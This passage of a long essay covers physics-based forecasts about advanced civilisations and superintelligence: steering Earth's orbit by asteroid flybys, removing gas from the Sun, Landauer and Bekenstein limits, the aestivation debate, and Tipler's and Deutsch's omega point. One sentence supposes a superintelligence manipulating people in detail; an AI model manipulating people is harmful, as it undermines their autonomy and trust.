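The most detailed scheme for steering a planet uses repeated corrections of this kind. In *Astronomical engineering* (2001), Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams considered how to move the Earth to 1.5 times its present distance from the Sun. A planet at that distance would receive as much sunlight in 6.3 billion years, when they expect the Sun to be 2.2 times as bright as now, as the Earth does today. They proposed using close flybys, in which one body gains orbital energy and the other loses it. Space agencies use the same method to speed up probes.

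The scheme needs a large asteroid or comet of about 10¹⁹ kilograms, on a long, narrow orbit that takes it out to 650 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and back in just under 6,000 years. A cycle goes like this:

1. At the far end of the orbit, where the object moves slowly, engineers adjust its course so that it will fall inward at the right moment.
2. It crosses just in front of the Earth, about 10,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre. Its gravity pulls the Earth forward, so that the Earth gains orbital energy and the object loses it.
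3. On the way out it passes Jupiter and takes back the lost energy.
4. Its new orbit is slightly rounder than the old one, and the engineers correct this when it reaches the far end again.

The Earth needs about a million such passages, or one every 6,000 years on average. Each gives it about 10²⁷ joules, and the early ones each widen its orbit by about 55 kilometres. A wider orbit takes longer to complete, so after a single passage the Earth would fall steadily further behind its forecast position. It would be on the opposite side of the Sun from that position in about 900,000 years, long before chaos had much effect.

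The whole move takes 8.7 × 10³² joules, nearly all of which comes from Jupiter, whose orbit shrinks by about half a per cent. Korycansky and colleagues estimate that, on optimistic assumptions, the engineers would supply about 10²⁹ joules. That is roughly one part in 9,000 of the total, or what the Sun gives off in a little over four minutes. The engineers might get this energy by fusing heavy hydrogen from the object's own ice, using around ten billion tonnes of ice per cycle.

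Such a small intervention requires precise timing. The object approaches the Earth at about 40 kilometres a second and has to arrive within 10 to 100 seconds of the planned time, after a journey longer than written history. Suppose the engineers can change its speed by 100 metres a second in total. Used about a day before the encounter, this corrects an error of up to about 100 seconds. Used about 46 days before, it could shift the arrival by nearly three hours. An early correction achieves more, but the engineers have to make it when they know least about how large the error will be, which is a reason to make several small corrections.

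Adding a flyby of Saturn could save energy but would require more precision. The correction at the far end of the orbit could fall from about 60 metres a second to about 10 centimetres a second, but only if the object passed Saturn within about 10 centimetres of the intended distance. If the engineers could manage only 100 metres, they would need a correction of a few metres a second. The Earth, Jupiter and Saturn line up closely enough for the ideal version only once in about 200,000 years, which would allow about 10,000 flybys before the Sun became too hot. Korycansky and colleagues accepted a less perfect alignment to fit in the million flybys needed.

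They called moving the Earth outward "almost alarmingly feasible", but the object's close passes would probably pull the Moon away unless some of the flybys were used to bring it along. The tides the object raised would make the Earth spin faster, though flybys on its outward leg would slow the spin again and could cancel the effect. As the Earth's orbit widened, it would cross regions where the other planets' pulls reinforce one another. They left open what would happen to Mars. If a body 100 kilometres across hit the Earth, it would sterilise the planet, at least down to the bacteria.

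### Removing gas from the Sun

Stars like the Sun do not magnify small disturbances the way the inner planets do, which is why Schröder and Smith could compute the Sun's future billions of years ahead. Removing a billion tonnes of gas from the Sun would make no noticeable difference, so engineers who want to change it have to move a noticeable fraction of its mass.

Gravity sets the minimum price. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface to a great distance takes an energy of

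GM/R ≈ 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass and R its radius. A tenth of the Sun's mass is 2 × 10²⁹ kilograms, so removing it takes at least 3.8 × 10⁴⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If engineers could capture all of this and waste none of it, the job would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years. (The calculation ignores the small changes in M and R as the gas leaves.) It needs several hundred billion times the energy that Korycansky and colleagues asked of their engineers, but the Sun itself supplies it, and three million years is short compared with the billions that remain.

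A swarm of mirrors around the Sun would first collect its light. Harry calculates that foil half a millimetre thick, made from 0.7% of the planet Mercury, would cover enough area. The swarm would then send the energy back to the Sun's surface and heat the gas there until its particles exceed the escape speed, about 620 kilometres a second. As gas leaves, the pressure in the core drops, fusion slows and the Sun becomes dimmer than it would otherwise be.

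Harry's civilisation removes matter from the Sun slowly, using about 1% of the Sun's output. Overcoming gravity at that rate takes at least about 0.08%, so the plan allows it to waste more than nine tenths of the energy. The Sun's hydrogen-burning stage then ends 5.1 billion years from now instead of 4.7 billion. The effect on the Earth is much larger, as its remaining time in the liquid-water zone increases from 1.7 billion years to 9.2 billion.

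A different schedule of gas removal would change how long the Sun burns hydrogen. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) describes simulations in which engineers remove gas at whatever rate keeps the sunlight on the Earth constant. If they began today and the Earth stayed at its present distance, the Sun's hydrogen-burning stage would last 10 billion years longer. If they let the Earth's orbit change and adjusted the removal to suit, the gain would be 6 billion years. In Harry's simulation, it was 0.4 billion. Someone who knows that engineers will remove gas from the Sun, but not on what schedule, cannot predict to within several billion years when its hydrogen-burning stage will end.

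Galaxies are even harder to move. Sawala and colleagues used a sideways speed for Andromeda that differs by about 30 kilometres a second from the one Wu and colleagues used, and this gap accounts for much of the difference between their forecasts. Changing Andromeda's actual motion by that much would take around 10⁵¹ joules, the output of a hundred billion Suns for about a million years. Most of Andromeda's mass is dark matter, which nobody knows how to push. A few objects inside a galaxy are easier to redirect. In a chaotic triple of black holes, a slight push at the right time could decide which one escapes, but anyone trying to control the outcome would have the same difficulty predicting it as an engineer steering Mercury.

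### What a plan does to a forecast

Dyson attributed the remark "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" to the mathematician John von Neumann. The remark described von Neumann's hopes for using large computers on the weather. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces it to page 182 of Dyson's *Infinite in All Directions*, where Dyson recalled a talk at Princeton in about 1950, so the wording is apparently Dyson's and not a direct quotation.

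Von Neumann's idea has so far failed for the weather, which forecasters predict several days ahead but nobody controls. A controller has to notice an error and correct it before it grows too large. In the atmosphere that leaves a few days to act across the whole planet, while in the solar system it leaves millions of years. Planetary orbits may therefore suit von Neumann's idea better than the weather did, provided that somebody has the means to correct them and keeps doing so.

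Controlling a planet's orbit can make its position more predictable. Without engineers, an astronomer cannot say where on its orbit the Earth will be in 500 million years. If engineers are keeping the Earth to the timetable, an astronomer with a copy can predict its position to within 150 metres. The laws of gravity are the same and the motion is still chaotic, so an uncorrected error would grow, but the engineers' corrections prevent this. The prediction holds only while the engineers are competent and nobody is working against them.

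An astronomer who does not know about the engineers can no longer rely on forecasts that used to be safe. Without agents, the Earth will very probably be at about its present distance from the Sun in four billion years, and the Sun will be as bright as stellar theory predicts. If agents with unknown intentions are present, the Earth may by then be well on its way outward and the Sun may have lost a tenth of its gas. Agents hardly worsen forecasts of where the Earth will be along its orbit, because chaos already makes that unpredictable so far ahead.

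These problems are hard for different reasons. The position of an unattended Earth in 500 million years cannot be predicted because errors grow, and faster computers would not help without impossibly exact measurements. For a long time, the obstacle to calculating Mercury's odds of a collision was a lack of computer time. Laskar estimated that he needed three million hours of processor time, and later more than five million, but no French computing centre would give him even 300,000. After a new supercomputer opened near Montpellier in 2008, he and Gastineau used it to finish the calculation in about six months.

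When the Earth's future depends on engineers, the astronomer may lack only a small piece of information. Suppose the engineers can leave the Earth alone, hold it to a timetable, or move it outward. An astronomer could learn which plan they have chosen by asking them, without a better telescope or a larger computer, but could not work it out from the positions and speeds of the planets, at least until the work begins. After that, an astronomer who watches a large asteroid pass in front of the Earth every 6,000 years could infer the plan, but would still have to judge whether the people running it will go on for another million years.

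## What physical law rules out for any mind, and what it leaves open

A superintelligence could not send a signal faster than light, however advanced its engineering. Physical limits like this one apply to any mind, whatever its goals, including minds that do not exist yet. If natural law alone can be used to predict anything about a superintelligence, the prediction will most likely come from these limits.

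### How far anyone can reach

Nothing that anyone does on Earth today can affect a star 1,000 light-years away for at least 1,000 years. To cover a distance d, any influence needs a time of at least

t = d/c

where c is the speed of light. Suppose the star is due to become a red giant in 500 years. The probability that somebody setting out from Earth today prevents it is exactly zero, and an astronomer can know this without any view on politics. But somebody else may already live next to the star.

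The expansion of space adds a limit that no amount of patience can overcome. In the late 1990s astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, as it would if empty space had a constant energy of its own. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out what this would mean for living things. In such a universe, space eventually carries an object at distance d away from us at a speed

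v = H · d

where H is a constant that depends on the energy of empty space. At a distance of c/H, about 18 billion light-years by their estimate, this speed equals the speed of light. That distance is the cosmic event horizon, and a signal that leaves the Earth today will never arrive at anything now beyond it. Relativity permits this, because it limits how fast things move past one another, while the space between distant galaxies can stretch at any rate. In a little over two trillion years, light from everything outside our own supercluster of galaxies will have stretched so much that nobody here can detect it.

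Travellers slower than light can reach less. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) estimated in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation whose probes travel at half the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 4 billion light-years away. The matter within that range, most of it dark matter, totals 6.3 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms. At 99% of the speed of light, the range is about 13 billion light-years and the mass is 36 times as great. These figures are upper limits, and a civilisation with no interest in other galaxies will fall far short of them.

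### The price of erasing a bit

A computer erases a bit when it sets it to 0 regardless of whether it held a 0 or a 1. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into one, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 has to survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, uses this reasoning to explain a result that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit into surroundings at temperature T produces heat of at least

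E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A civilisation that captured the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and used it only to erase bits at 300 kelvin could erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second, because Landauer's principle requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure at that temperature. At 3 kelvin the minimum energy is a hundredth as large, so the limit rises to about 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ bits a second.

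The colder computer needs far more room, because it has to radiate its waste heat and cold surfaces radiate weakly. A sphere that radiates the Sun's entire output at 300 kelvin has a radius of 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 3 kelvin, the sphere is barely warmer than the 2.7-kelvin radiation that fills space, left over from the Big Bang, and it needs a radius of about half a light-year. A message would take about a year to cross it.

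This budget limits how much a civilisation can compute, not what it computes. The formula depends on temperature and a constant, but not on what the bits mean. One civilisation could use its 10⁴⁷ erasures a second for chess and another for music, and an observer would measure the same heat from both. A third could leave the sunlight unused.

Landauer's formula limits how much a computer can calculate only if the computer erases information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then runs backwards until its memory returns to its starting state. Such a computer could in principle use as little energy per step as its builders liked, but parts fail and stray heat flips bits, and correcting those errors requires erasing. So 10⁴⁷ is the maximum number of errors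 a Sun-powered civilisation could correct each second. A forecaster would need to know how often the civilisation's machines make errors to calculate a limit on its thinking.

### The most that a kilogram of matter can compute

Lloyd also described a limit on speed that applies to reversible computers too. According to a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one before, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

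2E/πħ

operations a second. Lloyd applied this to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Counting all the energy in its mass (E = mc²), he got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The design makes no difference to the total. If the builders divide the energy among more parts, each part runs more slowly.

Energy and size together also limit memory. Jacob Bekenstein's bound on the information in a sphere of radius R with energy E is

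I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

in bits. For a kilogram within a radius of five centimetres, this comes to about 10⁴². Lloyd's own estimate for the laptop is far lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he worked out how many different states radiation could take up in that volume. The machine's matter would have to turn into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound, and a kilogram squeezed into one is so small that it holds fewer than 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

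Lloyd did not expect anyone to build the laptop. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, a box the size of a milk carton would need about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to clear the errors, slightly more than the Sun's output. Ordinary matter that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. But the laptop's higher figure is the right one for ruling things out, because it doesn't depend on the builders' skill.

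A computer with the mass of the Sun, running at Lloyd's limit for the next five billion years, would perform about 1.7 × 10⁹⁸ operations. In chess, if each position had 35 legal moves and each line of play took only one operation, the computer could check every line to a depth of 63 moves, counting both sides. Many games last longer than that, so no mind with that mass and that much time could choose its opening move by checking every possible game to the end. This is a firm prediction about a superintelligence from physics and arithmetic, but it leaves open which move the superintelligence would play.

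### Whether life can last for ever

The limits so far concern what a mind can do in a second or within a given distance. In his third lecture, Dyson asked whether there is also a limit on how much living anyone can do in total if energy is finite and the universe keeps getting colder.

He first assumed that consciousness depends on how a thing is organised, not on what it is made of, so that life could in time move from flesh into something that works in the cold. He then proposed what he called the biological scaling hypothesis. If one could copy a creature exactly, with every energy in it reduced by the same factor, and put it in surroundings colder by that factor, then it would live more slowly by that factor and would not feel any difference. At half the temperature it would think at half the speed. Its power consumption would fall to a quarter, because each bit it processed would cost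 half as much and it would process half as many bits a second. Each moment of experience would therefore cost half the energy. In symbols, the total experience u and the power m are

u = f ∫ θ(t) dt

m = k f Q θ²

where θ is the creature's temperature, f a constant, and Q the number of bits it has to process in each moment of consciousness. Dyson put Q at about 10²³ for a human being, who gives off around 200 watts at 300 kelvin.

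Cooling down is not enough on its own. As a body cools, the most heat it can radiate falls as the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces, so below a certain temperature a creature that never rests would overheat. Dyson proposed that a society could hibernate for longer and longer periods while continuing to radiate heat.

Suppose a society's temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall with time as t⁻ᵃ. Its experience then accumulates at a rate proportional to t⁻²ᵃ, while it uses energy at a rate proportional to t⁻³ᵃ. Dyson chose a = 3/8, which makes these rates proportional to t⁻³ᐟ⁴ and t⁻⁹ᐟ⁸. Over all future time, the first adds up to an infinite total and the second to a finite one, so the society could have endless experience on a finite store of energy. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as the human race in 1978 would need about as much energy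 as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Dyson had not designed the creatures, and the physicist Steven Frautschi found a difficulty with building them. In *Entropy in an Expanding Universe*, Frautschi (1982) imagined a civilisation that tows black holes together from an ever larger region and lives on the radiation they give off. Its inhabitants live in a framework of solid rods around the merged black hole, and the framework has to grow as the hole does. But over about 10⁶⁵ years, quantum effects rearrange the atoms in any solid, so that even rock flows like a liquid, and the inhabitants have to keep repairing the framework. Each time the universe becomes eight times as old, the mass in need of repair doubles, while the power from the black hole falls to a quarter. Eventually, the repairs need more power than the black hole supplies. Frautschi concluded that the scheme fails for life based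 on solid structures, but he left open whether life could take some other form, such as a cloud of dust.

The accelerating expansion of the universe is a more serious problem for Dyson's argument. Krauss and Starkman pointed out that a universe in which empty space has a constant energy density also has a minimum temperature, because its event horizon produces faint radiation that never cools below that level. Sandberg and colleagues put this minimum at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Life could go below it only by running refrigerators, which use more energy than they save. Once a society has cooled to the minimum, it can no longer reduce the energy needed for each moment of consciousness, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of moments.

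Krauss and Starkman also argued that life must eventually end in any expanding universe. They reasoned that no civilisation could ever collect more than a finite amount of energy, and that the alarm clocks that wake the sleepers would sooner or later break, with nobody awake to mend them. A finite memory also has to erase old contents to make room for new ones, so thinking can't be reversible for ever. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson defended his core argument by supposing that life works like an analog computer instead of a digital one. He had already noted in the 1979 lectures that an analog memory can keep growing. For example, one could store information in the angle between two stars and measure it to more and more decimal places as the universe expands. But *The Beginning and the End* adds that the scheme does not work if the expansion keeps accelerating. In that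 case, Krauss and Starkman have the stronger argument.

If Krauss and Starkman are right, natural law limits every civilisation, whatever it wants, to a finite total of experience. The limit is very distant, since they estimate that civilisations would have enough energy to last 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years. Civilisations could still choose between living "for the moment in high-powered luxury" and simplifying life step by step until consciousness fades. Dyson's long sleeps are a prediction only about beings who want to go on for as long as possible.

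### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues used the falling temperature to predict what advanced civilisations are doing now. They wanted to answer Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no sign of other civilisations if they exist. They suggested that the civilisations are asleep, and called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

By Landauer's formula, the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature. The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin and will reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today. On these figures, the energy in the Earth's mass, if used then, would support more computation than burning the whole observable universe now. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore collect its materials, shut down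 nearly everything and wait.

The argument depends heavily on the condition about what the civilisation wants. Sandberg and colleagues defended this condition by arguing that almost any goal benefits from more resources and more computation, but the civilisation also has to be extremely patient. A factor of 10³⁰ over 1.4 trillion years equals compound growth of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. A civilisation that discounts future computation by more than one part in 20 billion a year will prefer to use the energy now. Sandberg and colleagues replied that sleepers might count only the time they experience, in which case the wait would seem instantaneous. They also acknowledged that the argument would fail for beings who could turn energy into something they valued without computing.

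Charles Bennett, who had discovered reversible computing, objected to the physics. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that a civilisation does not have to send its waste heat into the background radiation. It can put the disorder from its erased bits, which physicists measure as entropy, into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. Suppose it has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running between them can power the erasing, and the disorder goes into the cold rock. This can continue until both rocks are at the same temperature. If S is the entropy of the two rocks at the start and S_max their entropy at the end, the number of bits erased is

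(S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

The temperature of outer space does not appear in this formula, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting. The present universe is full of stars, planets and gas at different temperatures, all of which can be used in the same way as the rocks.

Waiting pays only after the civilisation has used up every such difference and has nothing left to exploit except the gap between its own store of matter and the colder sky. For a store with heat capacity C at temperature T_R under a sky at temperature T, Bennett and colleagues calculated that it can erase at most

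N = (C/(k ln 2)) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

bits. If the store is at 6 kelvin and the sky at 3, the second bracket is about 0.31. If the civilisation waits until the sky is at 0.03 kelvin, it is about 194, or some 630 times as much. So Sandberg and colleagues were right about this late stage. But even then, Bennett and colleagues noted, a civilisation could postpone the need to wait by walling off parts of the background radiation and using them as further stores, for as long as it could find more matter to build the walls. They concluded that no civilisation has a reason to sleep until it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has fully exploited it.

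The two papers assume the same goal for an imagined civilisation but make nearly opposite predictions. In one, the civilisation stays dormant for a trillion years. In the other, it immediately starts taking over as much of the universe as it can. The predictions differ because the papers disagree about thermodynamics. Bennett and colleagues, who predict immediate expansion, seem to be right about the physics, at least for a universe as far from equilibrium as ours. But Landauer's formula predicts conduct only when combined with an assumed goal, so the prediction can be no more reliable than that assumption. A civilisation that wants only a pleasant billion years on its home planet, for example, has no reason to sleep or to expand.

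### Chaos as a ceiling on forecasts

A superintelligence has to make predictions in order to plan, and chaos limits its predictions as it limits ours. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this limit to question the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind could do almost anything. It considers a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. After about ten days, a weather forecast is less accurate than a guess based on past records of the local climate. Better measurements would extend this limit only a little, as with the planets, and quantum uncertainty prevents further improvement at the scale of atoms.

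Pinball illustrates how soon prediction can fail. Each time the ball hits a bumper, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. Someone who knew its position to within the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would be wrong by more than a centimetre after 12 bounces.

Intelligence can still be useful for predicting chaotic systems, and Heninger and Johnson do not claim otherwise. Forecasters who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next year can still say how often it rains in that month. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the human brain is partly like this, because experiments have found chaos in single neurons and small networks of them, but they say nobody yet knows whether it carries through to the behaviour of the whole brain. If their suspicion is right, some of what people do is unpredictable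 to any mind, and a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate them in detail over a long period.

The usual reply is that chaos does not keep a superintelligence from being far more capable than people. People live in the same chaotic world, and they build bridges, win wars and land probes on other planets by finding the parts of it that are regular enough to plan around. Chaos would leave a superintelligence little room for improvement only if people had already found nearly all of those regularities. Nobody has shown that they have, and continuing scientific progress suggests that they have not.

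An agent can also deal with chaos without predicting it. A pinball player can't foresee the twelfth bounce but doesn't need to, because the ball comes back to the flippers and the player can aim it again. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically when left alone, but rapidly vibrating its support can hold it upright. Both are small examples of the kind of control the engineers used to keep the Earth to a timetable. A planner who finds that one scheme depends on the weather a year ahead can often choose another that doesn't.

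The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Heninger and Johnson are right that no mind could work out the answers to some questions in advance, and the reply is right that this places no particular limit on what a mind can bring about. Chaos supports a few negative forecasts about a superintelligence. For example, it will not be able to work out today whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon ten years from now. But if it could control the weather and wanted to, it could announce the rain and then produce it, so even this forecast depends on assumptions about what it can do and what it wants.

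### What it means for a law to constrain a mind

Whether the speed of light is like a wall that a superintelligence would run into depends on what laws of nature are. The main views on this have different consequences for predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

People who think that laws make things happen would expect the laws to limit minds that nobody has built yet. But laws in this sense govern everything a mind does as well as what it fails to do. They produce both the heat from its computers and its decision to drain a star or leave it alone. A forecaster can use the limits without knowing the mind's detailed physical state, but needs to know that state to predict the decision.

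Followers of David Hume take laws only to summarise events, so in their view the speed of light does not constrain a superintelligence. If some mind a million years from now sent a faster signal, it would not have broken a law, because the statement that nothing travels faster than light would never have been one. Humeans can still use the limit for prediction. Neither they nor people who believe that laws govern events can see the future, and both have to work out the laws from the same observations. Both will therefore forecast with the same confidence that no signal outruns light, though they disagree about why.

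On the Humean view, a regularity in what capable minds do could be a law of nature. Suppose that every civilisation in the history of the universe that could drain its star did so. A statement to that effect would count as a law if it made the summary of all events much more informative without making it much more complicated. However, "civilisation" is a far more complicated notion than mass or charge. Nobody has evidence for such a law either, since we know of only one civilisation, and it can't yet drain its star.

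Constructor theory, a framework that Deutsch proposed and has developed with the physicist Chiara Marletto, treats laws in a third way. It starts from tasks, which are transformations such as turning hydrogen into helium. A constructor is anything that can carry out a task and remain able to do it again, such as a catalyst or a factory. A task is impossible if the laws forbid it. Otherwise it is possible, meaning the laws put no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably a constructor could perform it. Deutsch and Marletto hope to express all of physics as statements about which tasks are possible, which are impossible, and why.

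Sending a signal faster than light is an impossible task, so no mind, including a superintelligence, will do it. If removing a tenth of the Sun's gas is a possible task, as Deutsch argued, the theory implies only that it could be done. It leaves open whether anyone will do it, and when. Deutsch's argument about the Sun starts with a claim about what is possible, and its later steps concern knowledge and choice.

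A determinist can accept constructor theory, because sorting tasks into possible and impossible does not settle whether the future is fixed. Deutsch and Marletto would like to derive the laws of motion from their principles, but have not yet done so. For now, the theory is mainly a clear way to state the limits on a mind.

### If known physics is incomplete

All these limits come from current physics, and a superintelligence might know more. Dyson's forecast shows how quickly such results can change. In 1979 he proposed a scheme for endless life in an expanding universe. About twenty years later, astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion is accelerating, which undermines the scheme. His calculation was sound, but it assumed that the expansion would not accelerate.

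Conclusions drawn from the accelerating expansion of the universe could also be wrong. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out that the fate of the universe and of intelligence depends on the nature of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, and that its strength may change with time. If dark energy weakens, the event horizon and the minimum temperature may disappear, and more of the universe would come within reach. If it strengthens, it could eventually tear everything apart. Sandberg and colleagues noted that a civilisation would then have to use its energy before that happened.

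Other limits depend on theories that nobody has yet. Lloyd's figures for black holes can't be confirmed without a quantum theory of gravity, and he said that we would also need one to know whether anyone could reach them even in principle. Krauss and Starkman mentioned that a civilisation might escape their conclusion by creating a new universe and sending information into it, but they considered this far more speculative than the rest of their paper.

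Physicists constantly test the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics in many different ways, so a forecaster can rely on them more than on anything that depends on dark energy or the inside of a black hole. A future discovery might give a superintelligence powers that present physics rules out, or show that something now considered possible, such as travelling at 99% of the speed of light for billions of years, cannot be done.

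## Attempts to derive the aims of advanced minds from physics

Physics limits what a mind can do, and several scientists have argued that it also determines what minds will try to do. If any of them is right, an astronomer could work out from physics whether somebody will alter the Sun, and the missing probability p would no longer depend on politics. A principle of this kind can predict behaviour only if it rules out some conduct that the known laws allow, and its supporters then need evidence that agents obey it.

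### Tipler's omega point

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, made the boldest attempt. Like Dyson, he held that nobody can calculate the far future of the universe without accounting for intelligent life. The universe's large-scale motion is chaotic and people are also hard to predict, but Tipler (1994) claimed in *The Physics of Immortality* that the two kinds of chaos "cancel out". He argued that beings who want to survive must use the universe's instability to steer it, and that very few courses would keep them alive, so a forecaster who assumes they survive can roughly predict where they will steer.

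Tipler defined life as information that natural selection preserves. By this definition cars are alive, though they are not persons. He then set three conditions for life to continue forever. Information processing must continue until the end of the universe, the total amount processed must be infinite, and the amount stored must grow without limit. He added the third condition because a computer with a finite memory would eventually start to repeat itself.

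His argument then goes as follows:

1. The universe must stop expanding and collapse. If it expanded for ever, the parts of a civilisation would eventually lose touch with one another or become unable to build the ever larger memories they need.
2. The collapse must be lopsided. If the universe shrinks faster in one direction than in the others, radiation becomes hotter in that direction, and engines can run on the difference in temperature.
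3. The direction of fastest shrinking must keep changing. The universe has to shrink about 70-fold in one direction before light can travel all the way round it that way. Unless this happens in every direction, again and again, some regions lose contact for ever.
4. Such a collapse is unstable, so somebody has to steer it. The physicist Charles Misner had proposed the same pattern for the beginning of the universe, but gave it up because it was so unlikely to occur by itself.
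5. The steering has to happen everywhere. If living beings steered only their own region, it would shrink faster than the rest and cut them off. Intelligence must therefore fill the universe, or as Tipler put it, "Mere survival dictates expansion."

He called the end of this collapse the omega point. By an ordinary clock it arrives after a finite time, but beings who think faster and faster could have infinitely many thoughts before then. If the first round of the collapse takes a billion years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the infinitely many rounds take two billion years in total.

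The beings would also need more and more power. By Landauer's formula, a power P applied for a time t at temperature T can erase at most

Pt/(kT ln 2)

bits. If the temperature doubles in each round while the time halves, the power has to quadruple just to keep the number of bits per round the same. Tipler expected the collapse itself to supply it. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes more and more negative, and the energy available for other uses grows by the same amount.

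The conclusion depends on the premise that life continues for ever, which Tipler called the Eternal Life Postulate. Without that premise, the five steps describe only what beings would have to do to survive. Similarly, a doctor can work out what a patient would have to eat to live to 120 without showing that the patient will eat it.

Tipler did offer ways to test the theory. He analysed how life would move its information out of molecules and into something that could withstand the heat, and from this he predicted the masses of two undiscovered particles. He put the top quark at 185 GeV and the Higgs boson at 220 GeV, each give or take 20. (A proton has a mass of slightly less than 1 GeV.) Physicists announced the top quark in 1995, and its mass of about 173 GeV is within his range. They found the Higgs boson in 2012 at about 125 GeV, which is below his prediction by nearly five times the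 margin he allowed. This counts against the analysis, although a defender could revise it and keep the rest of the theory.

### Deutsch and the mile-high cathedral

In the last chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch defended the physical part of Tipler's theory but started from a different premise, which he called the Turing principle. According to this principle, it is physically possible to build a universal computer, one that could simulate any physically possible environment to any desired accuracy. Such a machine needs unlimited memory and an unlimited number of steps. Deutsch reasoned that, on plausible assumptions, only a universe that ends in an omega point allows infinitely many steps, so ours must end in one. Steering the universe towards an omega point would require endless new technology and therefore endless new knowledge. He accepted Popper's view that knowledge grows only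 through rational criticism, which requires intelligent beings, and concluded that intelligence will survive until the end of the universe.

Deutsch expected sceptics to object that people have only seen computers perform a finite number of steps in mild conditions. He answered that the Turing principle is the best available theory of computation, and that a principle of "approximate universality" would explain nothing. This is a fair reply to someone who has no rival theory, but the conclusion would still fail if astronomers found that the universe will not collapse.

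Even if a universal computer is possible, it also doesn't follow that anyone will build one. Deutsch, who believes that parallel universes exist, took "possible" to mean that a thing is actual in this universe or another. The Turing principle might then mean that every universe contains a universal computer, or only that some do, in which case ours could be one where nobody builds it. He followed Tipler in choosing "every" as the more natural reading, "given what little we know". His later constructor theory fits the weaker reading better, because in that theory a task can be possible even if nobody ever carries it out.

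Even on the stronger reading, the theory rules out very little behaviour. It excludes a universe in which every intelligent species gives up, but Deutsch accepted that our descendants need not take part, and wrote that if they decline, somebody else will do the steering. The theory therefore makes no prediction about any particular civilisation or superintelligence. It doesn't settle the future of the Sun either, because Tipler's schedule for the spread of life allows our descendants to either "control or abandon the Sun" within about five billion years.

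Deutsch considered why anyone would keep steering the universe when it had only a second left. He answered that the beings would be running on ever-faster computers, so they would experience an endless future in that second and have every incentive to protect it. This is a reasonable guess about beings who want more experience, but those who felt they had lived long enough would have no such incentive.

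Tipler argued that far-future minds would have enough computing power to simulate the whole history of the universe, including everyone who has ever lived, and that they would give the resurrected dead a pleasant eternal life. Deutsch agreed that the technology could do this if the omega point exists. But he called Tipler's account of what those minds will choose to do "a string of assumptions", and said that even if each is plausible, the result is only informed speculation.

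To show how unreliable such speculation is, Deutsch imagined a master builder from the age of the great cathedrals who, by a fluke, foresees today's building technology exactly. The builder sees that we could build a mile-high cathedral for a smaller share of our wealth than a modest one cost in his day, and he confidently predicts that such cathedrals will exist by the year 2000. Although he is right about the technology, he is wrong about what people want to do with it after only a few centuries. The gap between us and the minds near an omega point would be far greater.

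Tipler replied that the example fails because a mile-high building would cost too much even now, or some government or dictator would have built one for the prestige. He added that somebody will eventually build the cathedral, and that the master builder could do it himself as a hobby after his resurrection. Tipler may be right about the cost, since the world's tallest building, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, is 828 metres high, or about half a mile. But the example works just as well at that height, because the Burj Khalifa was filled with flats, offices and a hotel.

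Deutsch concluded that "we cannot know what they will want", citing Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Yet a few pages later he described the culture of the far future as presumably peaceful and benevolent, and inferred from Popper's philosophy that its members would oppose religious faith. He made these predictions because he thinks moral knowledge is objective and improves through criticism, as science does. If so, advanced minds might come to agree on a good deal, but nobody could work out today what that will be, for the same reason that nobody can state a future scientific theory. Deutsch himself expected them to continue to disagree passionately.

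### Tipler's answer to an accelerating universe

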